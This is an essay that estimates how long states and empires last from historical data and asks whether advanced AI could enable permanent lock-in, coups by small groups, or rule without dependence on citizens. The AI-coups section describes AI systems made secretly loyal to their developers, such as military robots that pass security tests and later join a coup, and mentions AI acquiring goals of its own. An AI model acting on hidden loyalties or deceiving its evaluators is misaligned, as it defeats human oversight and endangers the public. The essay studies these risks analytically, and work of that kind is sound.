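A state with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year has a 61 percent chance of surviving a century (0.995^100). Half of all such states end within about 138 years, but a few very long-lived ones raise the average lifespan to 200 years (1/0.005). Fewer than one in a hundred would last a millennium.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a state would need an annual hazard rate of about one in 1.4 million, some 7,000 times lower than that of past regimes. Some writers on AI have in mind regimes roughly this durable.

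### Whether states become safer with age

If rulers use their power to entrench themselves, a state's risk of ending in any given year should fall as the state ages. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires and found that an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives their average lifespan as 220 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.45 percent.

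Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated this analysis for 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, and a constant risk of ending again fitted the data well. Ciliberti suggests that empires don't become more secure with age because their rivals keep adapting too. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically ended while still near their largest size, so dominance over other peoples did not protect them for long.

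*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, instead found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This pattern appeared in both datasets they used, one of 324 premodern states and one of 291 polities from Seshat.

The two patterns are harder to tell apart than they sound. The table compares a constant risk of 0.5 percent with an invented risk that rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 percent over 200 years and then stays there:

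| Age in years | Still standing, constant risk | Still standing, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 70% |
| 200 | 37% | 37% |
| 500 | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.06% |

At 100 years, the difference is about 10 percentage points. With only 41 empires, the share still standing has a standard error of about 8 points, so Arbesman could easily have missed a rise of this kind. Ciliberti had a larger sample and a better chance of detecting it, but estimated the fitted curve's average from the same data used to test the curve, which makes the standard version of the test too lenient.

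The rise that Scheffer and colleagues found could also be partly an artefact. Their larger dataset, MOROS, includes a state only if its authority does not depend on the ruler's charisma (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). A realm that fell apart when its founder died may therefore not qualify, and many short-lived states left few records. Leaving out such cases makes young states look safer than they were and removes many of the failures of personal rule that matter most for the persistence hypothesis.

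MOROS also excludes 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, two of the longest-lived in Ciliberti's list.

Seshat splits long-lived states into shorter periods. If an analyst treats each period as a lifespan, many states will seem to end after about 200 years only because a coder divided them there. The match between the two datasets is also less reassuring because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS.

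Kemp, who worked on the study, answers some possible objections in a BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The trend remained when the researchers left out dynasties, and they used both early and late estimates for disputed dates. Kemp also cites separate evidence that the populations of Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before these societies collapsed.

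Other data show young political systems at greater risk of ending. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African countries, found that in some of them the risk was high when a political system was new, then fell, and later rose again. Most of the countries with this pattern had fragile governments.

None of these studies found that premodern states became steadily safer as they aged. If some states are sturdier than others from the start, the weak ones fail first, so the average risk among the survivors should fall even if no state becomes more entrenched. The absence of a fall therefore counts against the idea that states generally become harder to remove the longer they last. In the study by Scheffer and colleagues, the yearly risk stayed about the same after a state reached its 200th year, so states did not expire on schedule, contrary to what the title of Resilience's *States have a shelf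 life of about 200 years* (2024) suggests.

### When a state ends but autocracy continues

State lifespans are a poor measure of how long power stays concentrated. In MOROS, a state ends when it fully collapses, its form of government changes or its ruling elite changes. Kemp gives Rome's move from Republic to Empire as an example of a change in the form of government, so a state can end just as power becomes concentrated. The fall of a Chinese dynasty to a warlord also counts as an ending, although one autocrat replaced another.

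CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, describes a stricter version of the data on its website. In this version, a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This rule excludes most coups, but it also treats a republic that becomes a monarchy as one continuous state. Neither version measures how long autocracy lasted.

The 2026 autocracy study by Feinman and colleagues comes closer because it scores forms of government. They report that Teotihuacan was governed fairly collectively for centuries, and Monte Albán, in present-day Oaxaca, Mexico, for more than a thousand years. Shared power can therefore last at least as long as most empires did, even in large cities. If both forms of government can last for centuries, the longevity of some autocracies is not evidence that concentrated power is especially hard to undo.

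However, the study gives each of these two cities only one score. The claim that they stayed collective depends on how archaeologists interpret their remains, and a few decades of one-man rule might leave no trace. In the four places that the researchers scored for more than one period, including Rome and Angkor, the scores changed. This suggests that forms of government were less stable than the two Mexican cities imply, although the researchers may have been more likely to divide a history into periods when they knew something had changed.

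A better test would score many places every century and calculate separate hazard rates for autocratic and collective governments. The team includes each polity's duration as a possible explanatory factor, so anyone could attempt a first comparison with its public data. But duration measures how long a state lasted, not how long it kept the same form of government, and a comparison with only 40 observations could detect only a large difference.

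*Political science meets physical science* summarises work by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who found that modern autocracies born in revolution, such as communist regimes and Iran, lasted unusually long. They attribute this to united elites that had destroyed every rival elite and left citizens unable to organize. The same article counts long-established democracies among the most stable governments. The Soviet Union, a revolutionary autocracy, lasted about 70 years, long for a modern dictatorship but short for an empire.

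### The argument for lock-in through AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that the lifespans of past regimes would no longer be a guide to how long future ones could last if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans can. They claim it would be technically feasible for an institution run by such systems to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim is not a forecast that anyone will do so.

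The argument takes the main causes that ended past regimes and asks whether AGI could remove each of them.

- *Death of rulers.* People grow old, and their successors want different things. Software does not age, so an AI system could go on pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler had died.
- *Defection.* Past rulers depended on officials and soldiers who could disobey or change sides. AI systems built to serve the institution could do that work instead.
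- *Drift of values.* Each generation reinterprets what it inherits. An institution could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and restore any that had changed.
- *Outside rivals.* If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together, or one power had already defeated the rest, nobody outside would be strong enough to overthrow it.

The argument about drift relies on error correction. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong when a computer checks it. A majority vote among three independent copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a vote among five is wrong about 0.001 percent of the time. Adding more copies can make the risk as small as anyone likes, if the copies fail independently.

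Preserving a text is easier than preserving its interpretation. Many scriptures and constitutions have kept nearly the same words, but their interpretation has changed a great deal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution also preserve an interpreter, an AI system that can apply the original values to new situations. This works only if the builders can give the system the intended values and every later version keeps them.

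The argument is also more demanding because the yearly risks from independent causes roughly add up. Suppose a regime's 0.5 percent yearly risk is split equally among the four causes on the list, at 0.125 percent each. Removing three would raise its average lifespan from 200 years to 800. To last a million years, it would have to nearly eliminate all four, along with any cause nobody has thought of.

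### Which causes the databases record

Data on how often each cause ended past regimes would show how much removing that cause might matter, but they are patchy. The best records of rulers' deaths are modern. The Archigos dataset, which covers political leaders since 1875, distinguishes those who died in office from those removed by domestic rivals or foreign powers. Death may already be weakening as a cause of regimes ending. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup considers medical progress as one possible explanation.

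For earlier periods, MOROS marks the Chinese dynasties that fell to internal warlords or coups, which covers some cases of defection. Its creators plan to classify the end of every state as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a dynastic shift, and to add the main causes that scholars propose. These additions would identify the states that fell to outside rivals.

Value drift is the hardest cause to code. Seshat's entries on religion and law can show that a society's professed values changed from one century to the next, but not whether the change brought down a regime or followed its fall.

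James Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the history of Old World states. In the simulation, 30 percent of states collapsed from within, and growing rivals annexed the rest. But the largest empires all collapsed from within, because few rivals could invade them. If the simulation is right, a state that conquered the world would no longer face annexation, the most common way states ended, but could still collapse from within as the largest empires did.

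The result depends on the model's assumption that every agrarian state eventually has more would-be elites than positions for them. The assumption comes from Turchin's theory that agrarian societies go through "secular cycles" of growth and crisis that last two to three centuries, as *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* explains. An institution staffed by AI systems might have no ambitious elites, so the theory may not apply to it.

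### Why history can neither refute lock-in nor confirm it

Past regimes all had mortal rulers and human officials, so how long those regimes lasted reflects causes that, according to Finnveden and colleagues, an AI-based institution would not face. An engineer could learn little about steel bridges from the average lifespan of wooden ones if nearly all the wooden ones had rotted, but much more if floods had swept most of them away. Data on lifespans alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

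Even without AI, the historical record could not rule out rare states that never end. If a researcher picked 324 past states at random and found that every one had ended, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with nearly 1 percent of states being of this kind.

Defenders of the lock-in claim can give the same reply to almost any historical counterexample. When a sceptic points to a regime that fell, they can answer that it had mortal rulers, disloyal generals, changing beliefs or foreign enemies, since every past regime had at least one of these. But if no past case can count against the claim, past cases can't support it either. The evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, mainly from whether engineers can build AI systems that keep their goals and whether one institution could be free of rivals.

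Historical data can still be used to test parts of the argument. If removing a cause of collapse makes regimes last longer, regimes that faced less of it should have outlasted the others. The revolutionary autocracies, which had destroyed rival elites, did last longer than other dictatorships. But they also differed in ideology and in how they came to power, and a few extra decades are weak evidence about whether a regime could last millions of years.

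Historical data can also be used to test whether the causes are independent, and one study suggests they are not. *Alternation through Death* (2018) analysed 160 countries between 1960 and 2008 and found that violent rebellion was less likely in dictatorships with older leaders. Age made no such difference in democracies. The proposed explanation is that opponents can wait for an old dictator to die. If so, they would have a reason to rebel at once against a dictator who would never die, or whose AI system would rule in the same way after the dictator's death. A regime that no longer depended on its leader's lifespan could therefore be less stable, at least until it had also removed everyone's ability to rebel.

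## Whether findings about premodern states apply to AI

For most of recorded history, a long message rarely travelled overland faster than a relay of horses could carry it. A historian could have confirmed this from hundreds of cases, but the pattern depended on somebody having to carry the message, so the telegraph ended it. Governments also have a long history of trying to control the routes messages take. That pattern survived the telegraph because messages still had to pass through particular places. Britain cut Germany's cables in 1914 for much the same reason that earlier rulers guarded their roads.

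A finding about past states applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it still operates. More historical cases or a higher R² would not help establish this. Even if the mechanism still operates, AI might push it beyond anything past states experienced, and its effect there could be much larger or quite different.

### Soldiers and officials

Past rulers needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to fund both, and all of these people could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey nobody else. The leaders of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to those leaders, such as military robots that pass every security test and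 later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power this way, including in an established democracy.

Rulers have long looked for soldiers with no competing loyalties. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad, who had no local families to defend, and trained them as cavalry called Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power. AI systems might also turn on their owners if they acquired goals of their own, but an army that reliably obeyed one person would have no precedent.

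AI could also break the link that Feinman and colleagues found between competent officials and shared power. Autocrats who chose officials for loyalty often had to accept less competence, because a ruler's cousin might be bad at assessing taxes and the best assessor might not be obedient. A ruler with AI officials that were both obedient and competent would no longer face this choice. A capable administration would then be much weaker evidence that a government shared power.

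Current AI models cannot replace most senior officials. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found them weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. However, a repressive government could start by using AI for simpler work, such as watching camera footage or compiling lists of protesters.

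### AI revenue as a mine or a tax base

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about taxpayers. They think AI able to replace human labour would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine. Developing it takes enormous capital, so a few companies and states are likely to control it, and they could earn money from it without many people. Governments now pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government funded by AI revenue would lose this reason, as many oil states have. Countries such as Saudi Arabia still have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but a state that relied on AI would lack that reason because AI would not run out.

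The autocracy study suggests that a population of 300 million does not doom a country to autocracy. But it found that external financing tracked autocracy much more closely than population did, and AI could give rulers another source of income that does not depend on taxpayers. A state-owned data centre that sold AI services abroad would be much like a royal silver mine. It would also resemble a slave estate, because its labour force could not bargain.

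If AI income reaches many people and the government taxes them, the same finding counts against the worry. Two invented countries, Northland and Southland, might each raise 100 billion dollars a year. In Northland, four AI companies pay 80 billion of it. In Southland, 20 million households and small businesses use cheap AI in their work and pay nearly all of it. Southland's government has to keep millions of people willing to pay, while Northland's depends mostly on four companies. Northland's government may have to share power with those companies, but it has much less need to consult anyone else. Both countries' revenue would appear as taxes in official statistics.

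Even broad taxation would not always give people leverage. Suppose a state pays every citizen 20,000 dollars a year out of AI revenue and takes 5,000 back in tax. Its citizens pay tax, but they can't threaten to stop, because the money came from the state. Shares in AI companies would give people more to bargain with, though a government can find and seize shares more easily than grain hidden in a barn.

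Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a shift towards figures like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's as a sign that the curse is taking hold. We cannot learn from the ancient data what share is dangerous, because Feinman and colleagues mostly recorded whether a source of revenue existed, not how much it brought in. A state whose only external source was a royal mine would get the same score whether the mine paid for a tenth of the budget or nine tenths.

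### What oil states show

Modern oil states show how differently rulers with their own revenue can behave. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt can push autocrats to build a welfare state.

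Oman is a counterexample to the prediction that such rulers neglect their people, but not to the concentration hypothesis, because the sultan paid for clinics without giving up control. Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of revolt would still restrain a government that could use AI to detect nearly every plot and autonomous drones to defeat an uprising.

Norway is a better counterexample. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic countries did not. Strong institutions can apparently survive a windfall if they predate it. But about 70 percent of Norway's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers.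 Its experience does not show that a democracy would survive if the government no longer needed its citizens for any of these things.

### A lead of three months

A capability lead also depends on how quickly rivals can copy the new ability. Cavalry took many centuries to spread across the world, while AI spreads in months. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a publicly available closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

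The true lag may be longer. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Downloading a model also does not provide the chips needed to run millions of copies.

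How much a lag of three months matters depends on how much AI improves in that time. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every *D* months, and a rival is *L* months behind. The leader can then complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that *D* is about 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. The table uses this estimate for several lags and adds a hypothetical case in which progress is twice as fast.

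| Lag | Leader's advantage if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro when released) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 177 days (Amazon Ergo on 3 December) | 3.1 times | 9.4 times |
| 10 months (upper figure for private benchmarks) | 6.9 times | 47 times |

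The best public models complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. By this arithmetic, a model 93 days behind would do the same for tasks of up to about 15 hours. The leading model's owner would have a useful advantage, but hardly enough to dominate the world. A longer lag and faster progress could make the advantage much larger, although a ratio of task lengths does not translate directly into military strength.

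The calculation relies on the doubling time, which seems to be the more reliable part of METR's estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress on real work may be slower than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. Task lengths at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that is typical, a three-month lead matters less in practice than the table suggests.

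### Could the leader pull away?

A lead of months could be decisive because AI now speeds up AI research, so the leader might improve faster than everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

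Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers must be getting from AI. AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about tenfold.

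If rivals lacked this help, a three-month lead could grow into a much longer one. That has not clearly happened. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. But the same number of days covers more progress when models improve faster, and these figures leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from a single jump.

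Fast diffusion may also protect states from each other without protecting people from their own governments. If every government had the same AI within three months, none would have much of a lead, but each could need its soldiers and taxpayers less. Carvalho similarly says that the danger from a few dominant AI companies depends on how hard it is to catch up with the best models, but that the danger of elites no longer needing other people does not.

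### Whether concentration slows innovation

Concentrating power may also weaken the lead of those who hold it. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things, while central control is better suited to improving what already works. The Soviet Union sent the first human into space but fell behind in computing, where its centrally controlled hub at Zelenograd competed with Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. But Japanese companies devoted about two thirds of their research effort to improving processes, and Japan stalled when the most important innovations shifted to software.

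Frey sees the same danger today in China, where licences, credit and contracts increasingly go to politically reliable companies. He observes that the most innovative Chinese firms, such as DeepSeek, tend to lack strong political connections. He also worries about the United States, where a few companies dominate AI chips and models.

If Frey is right, a regime that rewards loyalty over competence will gradually lose its lead, which counts against the persistence hypothesis. But falling behind threatens only a regime that has rivals. The Soviet Union's weakness in computing mattered largely because the United States was ahead. A government that had already defeated or absorbed every competitor could stagnate and stay in power.

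AI might also make central control less of a handicap. Frey draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners lack local knowledge. Some premodern rulers governed with councils partly because they lacked it too, but AI could help a planner collect and use it. A single company could also set thousands of AI agents to work on different ideas, allowing a lot of exploration without independent firms.

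Part of Frey's evidence is out of date. He cited large language models' low scores on a reasoning test as a sign that scale was not enough, but models have since improved very quickly, and a few large companies have led that progress. Those companies compete with each other, so we cannot infer from it how fast a monopolist would have moved.

### A difference of degree or of kind

Feinman and colleagues argue that the differences between past and present are "more of degree than of kind". The links they found between finance, inequality and power in ancient polities resemble those that others have found in modern states. If rulers of ancient cities and modern oil states both tend to share power with the people they depend on, this mechanism has persisted through gunpowder, printing and industrialization. A reasonable guess would then be that it will also operate in an economy with advanced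 AI. Feinman and colleagues add that the causes are complex and not necessarily the same in every time and place.

Carvalho thinks AI may be a real break from the past. The machines of the industrial revolution took over certain manual tasks, and people moved to work that required more thought. If AI takes over the thinking too, there may be no other work for them to move to. Advanced economies responded to the upheaval of industrialization by building welfare states. He attributes this response to the threat of socialist revolution, so even that precedent depends on ordinary people being able to threaten their rulers.

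He suggests that colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies would be a closer parallel than earlier automation. That fits the theory about dependence fairly well, since settlers who wanted land often had little use for the people living on it. But these societies lost power to outsiders, so the parallel is less useful for predicting how a government would treat citizens who already have votes and courts.

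One can accept the continuity argument and still expect AI to have unprecedented effects. Every state in the databases needed people. Even a king with a silver mine needed miners and guards. A state run on automated labour would be far outside the range of these cases, so the data don't show what would happen in one. Power might become much more concentrated if rulers no longer had to bargain with anyone. But laws, elections and habits might still restrain them, since finance explained only part of the differences between past states.

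### Which hypothesis gains most

Moving from premodern states to AI strengthens the concentration hypothesis more than the others. There is reasonable historical evidence that rulers share power with people whose cooperation they need, and AI could be the first technology to remove that need almost entirely. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and a few people control the income from it, the theory predicts that power will become more concentrated.

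The dominance hypothesis loses the most historical support when applied to AI. The best evidence for it comes from centuries of war between states with similar weapons, while the AI scenarios would take years at most. The conquistadors did win quickly, but they needed huge numbers of local allies. A decisive lead is still possible if AI research keeps accelerating, but the evidence for that comes from measurements of AI, and the history of cavalry adds very little to it.

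The change is smaller for the persistence hypothesis. Drago and Laine fear that AI could make today's power structures "permanent and frozen". The short lives of past regimes are less reassuring if AI removes what ended them, but they are not evidence that rule will last. Frey's argument still gives a reason to expect concentrated power to weaken, as long as someone outside remains free to compete with it.
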